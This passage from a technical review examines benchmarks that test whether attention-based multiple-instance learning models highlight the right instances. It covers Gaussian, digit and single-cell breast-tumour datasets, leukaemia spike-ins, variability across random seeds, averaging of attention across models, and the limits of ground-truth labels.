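The cells come from *A Single-Cell Atlas of the Tumor and Immune Ecosystem*, in which Wagner, Rapsomaniki and colleagues (2019) measured 26 million cells from 144 breast tumour samples and 50 samples of other breast tissue. They used one set of antibodies for immune cells and another for tumour cells. They then sorted the epithelial cells, which line the milk ducts and give rise to most breast cancers, in four steps.

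1. They trained a small neural network to pick out the epithelial cells, which gave about 4 million.
2. They drew a subset of about 850,000, taking a smaller share of the cells from large samples so that these would not dominate.
3. They ran PhenoGraph, an algorithm that links each cell to the cells with the most similar measurements and divides the resulting network into clusters. The result depends partly on chance, so they ran it 100 times at each of two settings and kept the run that agreed best with the others. It had 45 clusters.
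4. They merged the clusters into nine groups with similar protein levels. Seven are luminal (L1 to L7) and two are basal (B1 and B2).

In a healthy breast, luminal cells form the inner layer of a duct and basal cells form the outer layer. Haab and colleagues turn the nine groups into three populations:

| Population | Cells | Typical proteins | Role under OR | Role under AND and XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
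| 0 | Luminal, L1 to L7 | Keratins 7, 8 and 18, in varying amounts | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| 1 | Basal, B2 | Smooth muscle actin, vimentin, a little keratin 5 and 14 | Key | Key |
| 2 | Basal, B1 | Keratins 5 and 14, vimentin | Absent | Key |

Haab and colleagues fill each bag by drawing cells at random from these pools, in the same proportions as the Gaussian vectors. Because B1 cells never appear in the OR bags, a model can classify those bags by telling basal cells from luminal ones. The AND rule is harder because the model also has to tell B1 from B2.

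Haab and colleagues chose B2 as the main key population because it is associated with triple-negative tumours. These tumours lack the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and the protein HER2, so drugs that target those molecules don't work on them. Wagner and colleagues found many B2 cells in triple-negative tumours, but they had only six such samples, two of them from patients who had already received chemotherapy.

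Wagner and colleagues think the basal cells in their non-tumour samples were probably myoepithelial cells, which are a normal part of the duct. Tumour cells dominate luminal groups L3 to L7, so the "irrelevant" luminal population contains many cancer cells. This doesn't affect the scoring, because the builder's rule sets the bag labels, but a high IAUC on these bags is not evidence that a method can find cancer cells.

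The cell proportions are also far from those of most tumours. Half of the cells in a typical positive OR bag are basal. Of the 135 luminal tumour samples in the survey, 130 had between 0 and 5 percent basal cells, with a median of 0.35 percent. At that median, a bag of 250 cells would contain about one basal cell.

In other respects the cells are much more realistic than Gaussian vectors. Some proteins are either present or absent, others vary gradually from cell to cell, and many rise and fall together. The populations also have subgroups, with at least five of the 45 clusters on the basal side. A benchmark builder could therefore compute the IAUC for each cluster to check whether a model highlights all the key cells or only the most common type, but Haab and colleagues report only the overall IAUC.

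### Labels computed from the model's inputs

Wagner and colleagues computed the clusters from protein measurements, and the models of Haab and colleagues take 27 protein measurements as input. The two sets of proteins are probably the same, since Wagner and colleagues used 27 proteins in another analysis of the epithelial cells and María Rodríguez Martínez worked on both studies. If they are the same, each cell's hidden label depends only on the model's inputs.

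This makes the single-cell benchmark easier than it looks. In the Gaussian design, the builder picks a population and then adds noise, so some vectors fall among the wrong population and no method can exceed an IAUC of 0.92 on the OR task. In the single-cell design, cells are labelled from measurements that already contain noise. A basal cell with a badly wrong reading gets the label of whichever group the reading resembles, and an explanation that repeats this mistake is scored as correct. Relabelling every Gaussian vector in the OR task according to the nearer of the two means would likewise raise the highest possible IAUC from 0.92 to 1 without changing the vectors.

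Labels derived from clusters are easy to learn. The network that picked out the epithelial cells was also trained on such labels, and with a single hidden layer of 20 units it matched them on 99.5 percent of held-out cells. Separating basal from luminal cells should not be much harder, because neither basal group expresses keratins 7, 8 or 18. The highest possible IAUC for OR is therefore probably close to 1, which makes the average of 0.76 that Haab and colleagues report less impressive than the 0.75 on Gaussian vectors.

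The circularity does little harm when a researcher compares explanation methods with one another, because every method is scored against the same labels. It matters more when interpreting a good score. A biologist may hope to find cells that differ in some way the antibodies don't measure directly, such as a mutation, and these bags can't test whether a method finds such cells.

The cluster boundaries are also partly arbitrary. Wagner and colleagues compared their PhenoGraph runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The average was 0.81 when the algorithm linked each cell to its 100 nearest neighbours, and 0.63 with 30. The runs probably disagree mostly about which of several similar clusters a cell belongs to, and merging 45 clusters into three populations would remove much of that disagreement. Cells on the border between B1 and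 B2 could still be assigned to the other population, which would affect the AND and XOR labels of a bag when such a cell is the bag's only one from its population.

A benchmark builder can avoid the circularity by defining cell types with some markers and training the model on others. Arvaniti and Claassen (2017), in *Sensitive detection of rare disease-associated cell subsets via representation learning*, did this with blood samples, some of which other researchers had exposed to signalling molecules. They trained their model, CellCnn, to recognise the exposed samples from 14 proteins inside the cells, and held back ten surface proteins that identify immune cell types. For the signalling molecule GM-CSF, the surface proteins showed that the highest-scoring cells were monocytes and dendritic cells, the types that biologists expect to respond.

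A builder could apply the same approach to the breast cells, defining the populations by their keratins and training the model on the remaining proteins. The model could still learn because the proteins are correlated, but the highest possible IAUC would fall below 1 and the builder would have to estimate it.

### What mixing the cells removes

An artificial bag can contain cells from dozens of patients, whereas a real sample comes from one. Wagner and colleagues found large differences between tumours. In 62 of the 144 tumour samples, one of the 45 clusters made up at least half of the cells. The more abnormal a tumour's cells were, the less they resembled cells from other patients.

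Randomly mixing cells into bags averages out the differences between patients. A model trained on real tumours could fit the labels by learning to recognise individual patients, and its attention might then fall on whatever makes each patient unusual. Random mixing mostly prevents this, so attention probably looks better on the mixed bags than it would on the same cells in their original samples.

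Some patient differences may remain after the mixing. B2 cells are abundant mainly in the six triple-negative samples, so a few patients may supply many of them. A model could then learn features specific to those patients instead of what B2 cells have in common. Haab and colleagues do not mention using different patients for the training and test bags, which would be the obvious way to check for this.

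Mixing can also hide technical differences between batches, but this dataset had few. Wagner and colleagues tagged the cells of each sample with a barcode of metals and stained the samples together. They found negligible correlations between the main patterns of variation and the operator, hospital, plate, date or transport time. Someone building a benchmark from less carefully collected data can't assume that batch differences are this small.

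Haab and colleagues based the AND and XOR rules on general findings about tumours, not on data from these cells. There is no evidence here that B1 and B2 cells help or hinder each other. The survey could not have provided any, because Wagner and colleagues collected the samples prospectively and had no data on patient outcomes. Many of the B1 and B2 cells in a bag also come from different tumours, so they can't have influenced each other's proteins.

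### Spiking leukaemic cells into healthy marrow

Another way to get known labels is to add diseased cells to a healthy sample. After leukaemia treatment, a few cancerous cells may survive among a very large number of healthy ones, and doctors need to find them. Arvaniti and Claassen simulated this situation using mass cytometry data from bone marrow.

1. They split the cells of a healthy marrow sample into two parts and kept one part as a healthy example.
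2. They mixed the other part with leukaemic blasts, the immature cells that mark the disease, from a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). They used 500, 250 or 50 blasts among about 500,000 cells, which gives witness rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 percent.
3. They trained CellCnn to classify each sample as healthy or as one of two genetic subtypes of AML.
4. They ranked the cells in the test samples by CellCnn's scores and compared the ranking with the list of added blasts, using precision–recall curves, which suit such rare cells better than the IAUC.

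CellCnn scores cells with filters instead of attention. Each filter computes a weighted sum of a cell's markers, and in this experiment the prediction for the sample depended on the highest score from each filter. The filter scores serve as the explanation.

CellCnn detected the blasts in test samples from patients it had not seen in training, and its precision stayed largely unchanged as blast frequency fell from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. At 0.1 percent, it did better than outlier detection, the clustering method Citrus, and ordinary classifiers trained on single cells. In a separate test, where each model had to detect one patient's blasts, CellCnn worked at frequencies down to 0.005 percent.

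At blast rates below 0.1 percent, Arvaniti and Claassen filled half of each CellCnn training input with cells that looked unlike those in the healthy samples. This presumably raised the share of blasts far above the nominal rate. The approach is legitimate, since it needs no cell labels, but it means that 0.01 percent is not the actual witness rate in those inputs.

The spike-in labels are also less independent than they seem. The researchers identified the blasts partly by CD34, a surface protein that was one of the markers CellCnn used. The blasts and the healthy cells came from different people. All the training blasts for each subtype came from one patient, so a model could have learned features specific to that patient, but these would not have helped it on the test patients. A consistent difference between the leukaemia and healthy samples, such as in how the laboratories handled them,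 would have helped on those patients. A useful control would be to spike normal cells from the leukaemia patients into some of the healthy samples. If the model scored those cells highly too, it would be detecting where the cells came from.

Arvaniti and Claassen also ran a weaker check, testing whether a model rediscovers a known cell type in real samples. They trained CellCnn to tell which of 20 blood donors had previously had a cytomegalovirus infection. In 81 of 100 repetitions with different training donors, it selected a rare type of natural killer cell that an earlier study had described. This is reassuring about that cell type, but it can't show how many other relevant cells the model missed.

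### Cells labelled by pathologists

If an expert labels the cells of real patients, neither mixing nor spiking is necessary. *MMIL* (Craig, Keyes and colleagues, 2024) used 800,000 bone marrow cells from 13 patients with AML and three people without leukaemia. A pathologist had marked every cell as a leukaemic blast or not. The witness rates and the differences between patients are therefore real.

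MMIL trains a single-cell classifier from patient labels alone. It treats all cells from healthy people as healthy and starts by giving every cell from a patient a 25 percent chance of being leukaemic. It then alternates between training the classifier on these probabilities and updating them with the classifier, until the probabilities stop changing. The 25 percent comes from a clinical guideline, because the data alone can't in general determine the right figure.

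The researchers left out one patient at a time and measured how well each classifier separated that patient's blasts from the other cells, which is the same calculation as the IAUC. MMIL averaged 0.751. A simpler classifier that treated every cell from a patient as leukaemic got 0.658. A third, trained directly on the pathologist's labels, got 0.945.

The last figure is the most useful for a benchmark builder because it gives a practical estimate of the best possible score when no formula is available. By this standard, MMIL got a little over halfway from chance to the score that the same type of model can reach with full information. Haab and colleagues could have made a similar estimate by training a classifier on the hidden labels of their breast cells.

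These labels also depend on the model's inputs, because the pathologist worked from the same markers. One of the most important was the level of ribosomal RNA, which is high in fast-growing blasts. In 13 runs without cell labels, MMIL never selected this marker as a sign of cancer. With one patient's cell labels, it did so in ten of the 13 runs, and its average score rose by 0.058. The score therefore partly measures whether a model uses the pathologist's criteria, and a model that found the same disease by other signs could lose points.

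Experts also disagree. Four pathologists had estimated the percentage of blasts in each patient's sample under a microscope, and the median gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 22.5 percentage points. We can't infer from this how often they would disagree about a single cell measured by mass cytometry, but it makes a perfect score unrealistic.

In a second dataset, from three patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the task was easier when blasts were plentiful. At diagnosis, MMIL scored 0.941 and the simpler classifier 0.923. In blood taken 15 days into treatment, when blasts were much rarer and may have changed in appearance, the scores were 0.815 and 0.662.

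### A digit stand-in for cells from the mouth

In *Oral cancer detection and interpretation*, Koriakina, Sladoje and colleagues (2022) used microscope images of about 308,000 cells brushed from the mouths of 24 patients, half of them with cancer. Expert labels were too scarce, so they built a second dataset, PAP-QMNIST, from handwritten digits. It matches the real data in the number of bags and of images per bag, and the digits have the colours, blur, noise and random rotation of the cell images. The 4s are key instances and appear only in positive bags. Nobody knows what share of the cells in a cancer patient's sample is malignant, so they tried positive bags with 5, 10 and 20 percent 4s.

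The study compared the attention model of Ilse and colleagues with single-instance learning, which gives every image the label of its bag and trains an ordinary image classifier. The attention model could not fit a whole bag into memory, so it worked on random portions of 500 to 2,500 images. With 10 or 20 percent 4s, both methods could find them. With 5 percent, the attention model became unreliable, and one version classified the positive test bags as negative and found no key instances. Single-instance learning still did well with two of its three network designs.

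It may seem odd that a method with so many wrong labels can win. Suppose positive and negative bags contribute equally many images, and a share $w$ of the images in positive bags are 4s. The best possible classifier then gives these probabilities that an image comes from a positive bag:

$$P(\text{positive bag} \mid \text{4}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{positive bag} \mid \text{other digit}) = \frac{1-w}{2-w}.$$

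At $w = 0.05$, the second probability is 0.49, so the 4s stand out. The ranking is correct at any witness rate, but the evidence becomes scarce as the rate falls. At 0.1 percent, only one training image in 2,000 would be a 4, which may be why single-cell classifiers did worse than CellCnn on the spiked marrow.

The failure at 5 percent is not a general limit for attention. A portion of 500 images contains about 25 of the 4s, and attention worked with only two or three key images per bag in the four-class task of Early and colleagues. But their models had 2,500 training bags, while each model here was trained on only 12 patients. With so few bags, a model can more easily fit the labels using features that match them by chance, and Koriakina and colleagues noticed that attention tended to be higher for images of a certain colour or orientation.

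The instance scores also exaggerate the failure. Koriakina and colleagues counted a key instance as found only if the model had classified its bag as positive. An attention model that ranked every 4 first but narrowly misclassified the bag would get no credit. They applied the same rule to single-instance learning, so the comparison is fair, but the scores reflect bag classification as well as explanation quality.

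On the real cells, single-instance learning classified more than 90 percent of patients correctly. To check the explanations, a cytotechnologist looked at 117 sets of images, each showing the 36 highest-ranked cells from a patient whom a model had classified as positive. The cytotechnologist found nothing suspicious in 93 sets, and benign changes or a minority of abnormal cells in another 21. Only three sets looked suspicious for a serious precancerous change. All three came from one patient, and single-instance learning had chosen the cells in each.

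Many of the top-ranked cells were normal cells from the surface of the mouth's lining. Koriakina and colleagues suggest that these happened to be more common in the cancer patients than in the healthy ones. If a normal cell type is twice as common in the cancer group, then by the formula above the best classifier gives it a probability of about 0.67, well above that of other normal cells. PAP-QMNIST copies the real data closely in other respects, but it can't reproduce this problem because only the 4s distinguish its two groups. Making one irrelevant digit more common in the positive bags could add it.

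### Scores for parts of a cell

A biologist who has found the important cells may also want to know which of their features matter. In *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) adapted four explanation methods to score individual pixels in blood cell images for an attention model that diagnoses types of leukaemia. An expert had annotated only a few cells, so they relied mainly on perturbation tests. In one, they removed the highest-scoring pixels, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell.

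The best method depended on the dataset. GradCAM, which weights the network's internal image maps by their gradients, performed best on one collection of blood smears. On the other, LRP was among the best in both perturbation tests, but the method that scored closest to it differed between the tests. Knowing which pixels make a cell leukaemic would help to settle such differences, but there is no agreed list of them.

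*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) covers large models trained on RNA measurements, including one that predicts how a cell responds when a researcher disturbs it. The paper compares explanation scores with known regulatory relationships in synthetic data. For a second task, naming a cell's type, it checks whether the model relied on established marker genes. Only the synthetic comparison has a known answer, as the bag benchmarks do, because a model may correctly identify a cell type from genes that are not on the established list.

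## One attention test run on all three designs

Haab and colleagues combined the three designs with the three labelling rules to make nine tasks, and ran the same four-step test of attention on each.

1. For each task, they searched a grid of configurations, meaning combinations of network size and training settings. The grid held 1,296 configurations for Gaussian vectors, 320 for digits and 432 for cells, and they trained each one from five random starts.
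2. They kept the five configurations with the highest accuracy on validation bags.
3. They trained each of those five another 100 times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights. That makes 500 models per task and 4,500 in total.
4. They computed the IAUC of each model's attention weights on the positive bags of a separate test set.

They called a configuration bad if at least 10 percent of its 100 runs had an IAUC below 0.65.

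| Design | Rule | Mean IAUC | Bad configurations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OR | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 |
| MNIST | OR | 0.80 | 0 |
| MNIST | AND | 0.69 | 2 |
| MNIST | XOR | 0.84 | 2 |
| Single-cell | OR | 0.76 | 1 |
| Single-cell | AND | 0.75 | 3 |
| Single-cell | XOR | 0.77 | 3 |

Suppose half of the cells in a bag are key, and the scores of the key cells and the other cells follow two bell curves of equal width. If a biologist takes the higher-ranked half of the bag, 68 percent of those cells are key at an IAUC of 0.75 and 61 percent at 0.65, compared with 50 percent if the cells are picked at random. A cut-off of 0.65 is therefore generous, because a run can pass it and still be of little use.

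The count of bad configurations is also a coarse measure of how often single models fail. All five configurations are bad on both Gaussian AND and Gaussian XOR, but 69 percent of single models scored 0.65 or below on AND, compared with 42 percent on XOR. On the single-cell AND task, where three of five configurations are bad, the failure rate was 10 percent. It averaged about 8 percent over the seven tasks other than Gaussian AND and XOR. Haab and colleagues conclude that attention is informative most of the time, which is fair for those seven tasks if one accepts their cut-off.

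AND gave the lowest scores on every design, although on cells the difference is tiny. At least some runs must have done worse than a model that attends to only one of the two key populations. On the digit AND bags, a model that picked out every 3 and treated the 9s like any other digit would score 0.75, but the trained models averaged 0.69. The Gaussian AND models also scored below what attention to one population can reach.

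### Accurate models with useless attention

Every model from the five Gaussian OR configurations classified all the validation bags correctly. In one configuration, the runs' IAUCs clustered around 0.75. In another, most runs were similar, but a minority scored about 0.5, which is chance. A researcher who trained one of those models would have a perfect classifier with a meaningless ranking of instances, and no way to tell that ranking from a good one. Haab and colleagues call this a silent failure.

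Two-dimensional plots of the Gaussian and single-cell OR tasks show each instance coloured by its attention weight. A good model gave nearly constant weights to the irrelevant instances. Among the key instances, its weights rose sharply with distance from the boundary between the populations. A bad model gave nearly the same weight to all instances except a small group, which were not necessarily key.

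The good models give key instances near the boundary about the same weight as irrelevant ones. Many pairs are therefore ranked in the wrong order, which lowers the IAUC and may explain why even these models stay well below the best possible score. The highest weights go to the clearest key instances, so a biologist who studies only the top few cells may do better than an IAUC of 0.75 suggests.

Other researchers have found the same gap. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024), which covers a task where a model compares one query item with a bag, reports that models can classify a bag correctly while picking the wrong key instances, and vice versa. On real head CT scans, Harvey and colleagues got a bag AUC of 0.919 with ordinary attention and 0.920 with a plain average of the slices, which can't locate anything. Their guided attention found the slices with bleeding much better than ordinary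 attention did, but the bag AUC rose only to 0.925.

### Choosing models by accuracy

Training from different seeds changes a model's accuracy as well as its attention. If the failures were concentrated among the less accurate runs, a researcher could avoid most of them by training several models and keeping the most accurate. To check this, Haab and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between validation accuracy and IAUC over the 100 runs of each configuration. They also measured the spread in IAUC (the highest minus the lowest) among the most accurate tenth of the runs. The table gives the largest and smallest spread among the five configurations.

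| Design | Rule | Rank correlation | Largest spread | Smallest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OR | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.65 ± 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | OR | −0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | AND | −0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | XOR | 0.12 ± 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Single-cell | OR | 0 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Single-cell | AND | 0.07 ± 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
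| Single-cell | XOR | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The two plain zeros are a convention, because all the models on those tasks had perfect validation accuracy and the correlation is undefined. The other correlations are close to zero, except on Gaussian AND and XOR. Gaussian XOR is the only task where choosing runs by accuracy clearly helps, since the correlation is 0.65 and the most accurate runs never differed by more than 0.28. On Gaussian AND the correlation is nearly as high, but one configuration had a spread of 0.69 among its most accurate runs.

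IAUC can't exceed 1, so a spread of 0.83 between the best and worst of these runs on MNIST XOR means the worst scored 0.17 or lower. Its attention was worse than random, ranking irrelevant digits above key ones in at least 83 percent of pairs. By the same reasoning, an accurate run on the single-cell AND task scored 0.19 or lower, and one on Gaussian OR, where the ceiling is 0.92, scored about 0.18 or lower. A biologist who followed the single-cell run would study mostly luminal cells, which the labelling rule ignores. Reversing the ranking would turn it into a good explanation, but only someone with instance labels would know to reverse it.

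Each spread depends on two extreme runs, so it shows that bad runs exist among the most accurate models but not how common they are. Where many models tie for the highest accuracy, the top tenth may include far more than ten runs, which makes a wide spread more likely.

The correlations have a different weakness, since all the configurations had already been selected for accuracy. Accuracy would probably predict the IAUC better over the whole grid, which must include some models that barely learned the task. But a practitioner would discard those models anyway and then face the choice Haab and colleagues studied, between models that all classify well.

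The runs of Haab and colleagues differ only in their seeds, yet attention ranges from good to inverted across them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) seems to contradict this finding. It argues that models with equal predictions differ in their explanations because they belong to different families, such as trees and linear models, and not because of random variation in training. Its main evidence is an experiment where feature rankings agreed perfectly within a family, but that experiment removed training randomness by design, so it can't show that this randomness leaves explanations unchanged.

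Seeds don't always matter this much. Attention's low two-sided score on the four-class digit bags of Hense and colleagues had a standard deviation of less than 0.005 over 30 repetitions. Relevant digits are rarer in those bags than in the bags of Haab and colleagues, so the models may have needed focused attention more, which would allow fewer different solutions.

Attention can also change within a single training run. *ASMIL* (Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention weights for the same tissue slide after successive passes through the training data. The weights kept shifting with four attention-based methods and two public slide collections. A heatmap may therefore depend on when training stopped, as well as on the seed.

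### Averaging the attention of 20 models

Since most runs were acceptable on most tasks, Haab and colleagues tried combining them. For each bag, they averaged the attention weights that 20 models gave to each instance, so the weights were still positive and summed to one. The 20 models came either from a single configuration with different seeds or from several of the best configurations. The table shows how often the IAUC was 0.65 or below, with the single-configuration column averaged over the five configurations.

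| Design | Rule | One model | 20 models, one configuration | 20 models, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OR | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian | AND | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian | XOR | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | OR | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | AND | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| MNIST | XOR | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-cell | OR | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-cell | AND | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
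| Single-cell | XOR | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging over several configurations removed the observed failures on seven of the nine tasks. Failures remained on Gaussian AND, where the rate fell from 69.3 to 15.3 percent, and on MNIST AND, where it fell from 12.3 to 6.0 percent. Haab and colleagues formed 30 groups of 20 models for each configuration and for each of five repetitions of the mixed version, so a rate of zero means no failures in about 150 groups. The groups presumably share many models, and a true failure rate of one or two percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

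On Gaussian OR, averaging within one configuration didn't help. The overall failure rate was 5.3 percent, but the method failed badly for some configurations and worked for the rest. If all the failures came from one configuration, about 27 percent of its groups failed. A user can't tell from the accuracy which configuration is bad, so mixing several is safer.

Averaging works well when the failed runs have nearly uniform attention. Suppose half the instances in a bag of 250 are key. One good model gives each key instance a weight of 0.006 and each of the others 0.002, while 19 failed models give every instance 0.004. The average is 0.0041 for key instances and 0.0039 for the others. The ranking is still perfect because the failed models add the same amount to every instance.

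A failed model with sharply focused attention does more damage. Suppose 19 models are good, with the weights above, and the last gives ten irrelevant instances a weight of 0.1 each and the rest zero. Those ten then average 0.0069, compared with 0.0057 for the key instances. The IAUC is still 0.92, so this group counts as a success, but the first ten instances on the list are all irrelevant. The failure rates in the table could therefore miss a serious problem for a biologist who reads only the top of the list.

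Haab and colleagues suspect that averaging failed where the models identified different instances as important, and suggest majority voting instead. Voting would help in the second example, because the focused model would count no more than any other. It would hurt in the first, because the arbitrary votes of 19 models that don't meaningfully favor any instance would outweigh the good model's vote. If most runs are wrong in the same way, neither averaging nor voting can recover the answer.

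Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is correct. For explanations that rank single features, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that a consensus over about 25 models was nearly stable. That stability is useful, because 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds had disagreed substantially about the order of 23 percent of feature pairs. But a stable consensus can still be wrong, and detecting the error requires hidden labels.

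Training 20 models is quick with networks as small as these. For the head CT scans, Harvey and colleagues report that one TransMIL run takes roughly nine hours, so 20 would take about a week of computing. Ye and colleagues propose a method that needs only one run. It keeps a second copy of the attention component, whose parameters are a running average of the first one's past parameters, and penalises the model when its attention differs from the copy's. This made attention more stable during training and improved classification, but stable attention may still focus on the wrong instances.

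### Comparing the three designs

Attention's average raw IAUC over the three rules is 0.78 on digits, 0.76 on cells and 0.69 on Gaussian vectors. The Gaussian score isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the Gaussian populations overlap, which lowers the highest possible score.

If the ceiling on digits and cells is 1, adjusting for each design's ceiling changes the order of the designs. On OR, Gaussian vectors move from last place to level with digits, at about 60 percent of the way from chance to the ceiling, and cells are at 52 percent. On XOR, digits are at 68 percent, and Gaussian vectors and cells are both a little over 50 percent. The Gaussian result on AND is still poor, at less than 25 percent.

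No formula gives the ceiling for the head CT scans, so Harvey and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier on the hidden labels. The classifier took a window of 12 neighbouring slices as input and reached an IAUC of 0.896. A better classifier could raise this estimate. Digits and cells in shuffled bags have no neighbours, so a classifier that takes single instances would be enough for them.

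The designs also differ in how far a builder can trust the hidden labels. Gaussian labels are correct by construction. For MNIST, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag 100 suspicious images among the 10,000 in the test set, and had five people look at each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and found 15 such labels, or 0.15 percent. The true number may be a little higher, because nobody checked the images that the software did not flag. At that rate, about one in three bags of 250 images contains a wrongly labelled image, too few to visibly affect an average IAUC. The clustered cell labels have no independent answer to check against, so their error rate cannot be calculated.

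| | Gaussian | MNIST | Single-cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of hidden labels | Exact | About 0.15% wrong | Depends on the clustering; error rate unknown |
| Highest possible IAUC | 0.92 for OR, about 0.90 for AND and XOR | Not calculated, probably near 1 | Not calculated, probably near 1 for OR |
| Need to learn an encoder | Hardly any | Yes, from raw pixels | Some; the inputs are already informative protein levels |
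| Realism | Low; round clouds with independent noise | Natural variation in handwriting, but artificial rules | Real cells with subgroups and correlated proteins, in artificial bags |
| Cost | Almost none; unlimited data | Free images; larger networks to train | Cheap to reuse, very expensive to measure anew |

The last entry depends on measurements that someone else paid for. *Single-Cell Profiling to Explore Immunological Heterogeneity of Tumor Microenvironment in Breast Cancer* notes that the survey behind the breast cells covered 73 proteins across its two sets of antibodies. The survey needed tissue from 194 samples. Someone building a benchmark for another disease or other markers may not find a published dataset that fits.

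The Gaussian design is the best choice for a first test of a new explanation method, because a low score there can't be due to wrong labels and the builder knows exactly how low it is. But it shouldn't be the only test. Mean IAUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.75 across rules on Gaussian vectors, but only from 0.75 to 0.77 on cells. Someone with only the Gaussian results would have wrongly expected very low scores for AND on cells too.

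### Limits of the experiment

Haab and colleagues presented this short study at workshops in 2022 and reported no uncertainty for the mean scores. The 500 models per task come from only five configurations, so a different five could have given noticeably different results. On the easy tasks, many configurations probably tied at perfect accuracy, which would make the choice of the top five largely arbitrary.

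The networks are also small. Larger models might fail more or less often, although the head CT results show that a large pretrained encoder doesn't remove the gap between accuracy and explanation.

Attention was the only explanation method in the experiment, so a failed run means only that the attention weights were uninformative. LRP might still have explained the model, since it far outscored attention when both were applied to the same trained models in the four-class digit task of Hense and colleagues. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran perturbation tests on tissue slides in 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and model, and found that Single, LRP and integrated gradients were generally more faithful than attention. Nobody has run these methods on the failed models of Haab and colleagues, though the experiment would take little effort and be informative.

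The high witness rates may have produced many of the failures, because a model gains little from focusing its attention when key instances are common. Rarer key instances would make attention more useful but would also be harder to learn from a bag label. The failure rates in these tables could therefore be higher or lower than those on tissue slides where the tumour covers one patch in a thousand.

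## When the hidden labels differ from what the model uses

A hidden label records how the builder's rule treats an instance, but an explanation should describe the trained model. An explanation that describes the model correctly can therefore lose points if the model has found another way to predict the bag labels. This is the main objection to benchmarks with known answers. High model accuracy doesn't remove the objection, because different rules can produce the same bag labels across a whole dataset.

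In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class. Each image had one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, rectangular in one class and round in the other. The network classified both images correctly, even when it was shown only the edge objects. When it was shown only the central objects, it got one of the two wrong, which is no better than guessing. An explanation that correctly ignored the central object would therefore lose marks against an answer key that listed both objects. Two training images constrain a network far less than thousands of bags do, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

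### Averaging is enough for the Gaussian OR task

The following calculation, which is this report's own, shows that the Gaussian OR task of Haab and colleagues allows a second solution. The centres of the two populations are 2 standard deviations apart, so along the line between them ordinary instances have mean 0, key instances have mean 2, and both have variance 1.

1. In a negative bag, the average of 250 instances has mean 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.06$.
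2. In a positive bag, each instance has an even chance of being key, so the average has mean 1. The variance of a single instance is $1 + 2^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$, which gives the average a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/250} \approx 0.09$.
3. A cut-off at 0.41 is about 6.5 standard deviations from both means. Fewer than one bag in ten billion falls on the wrong side.

A model that gives all instances the same attention weight can therefore classify these bags almost perfectly. Its IAUC is 0.5, because every pair of instances is tied. The bag averages also separate more than 99 percent of the AND and XOR bags if the classifier can draw a curved boundary and the benchmark builder creates the bags that lack a population by removing it and rescaling the others. On all of these tasks, focusing attention on particular instances would therefore do little to reduce the training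 loss.

The averaging model has not learned OR. Its cut-off corresponds to a bag with about 21 percent key instances, or roughly 50 of the 250. A bag with ten key instances is positive under OR, but this model would classify it as negative. Ordinary instances, which don't matter under OR, also affect its prediction. Adding about 350 of them to a typical positive bag would pull the average below the cut-off. The benchmark's own bags would not reveal the difference, because every positive bag has about 125 key instances.

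Attention's low score is fair. Its equal weights describe the averaging step correctly, but they explain the prediction poorly because the instances contribute very different amounts to it. If the model averages the raw numbers and then applies a linear classifier, each instance contributes its position along the informative line, divided by 250. Ranking the instances by that contribution gives an IAUC of 0.92, the highest possible score. LRP would produce this ranking from the same model whose attention weights score 0.5.

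A low IAUC for attention doesn't show that the model relied on something other than the key instances. That suspicion would be more reasonable if several unrelated methods all scored near 0.5 on the same accurate model.

The averaging solution depends on the high witness rate. At a rate of 1 percent, a bag of 250 has two or three key instances, which move the average by only about 0.02. That is a third of the average's standard deviation, so even the best cut-off would classify about 56 percent of the bags correctly.

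Benchmarks for graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked items, have the same problem. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes five pitfalls in which the model doesn't use the links listed in the answer key, so no explanation method could be expected to find them. One pitfall is redundant evidence. If a graph contains two patterns and either is enough to determine its class, a model needs to detect only one. A bag with 125 key instances is an extreme case, since the model could rely on only the most recognisable ones. Another pitfall is that a model can treat one class as the default and detect only evidence of the other, so an explanation method has nothing to find for the default class.

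### Features that help only by cancelling noise

When the parts are features rather than instances, even the best possible model can differ from the rule. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a medical test. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone doesn't help predict who is ill. A model can still diagnose better if it is given the patient's sex, because it can subtract the normal level for that sex. Statisticians call a feature like sex in this example a suppressor variable.

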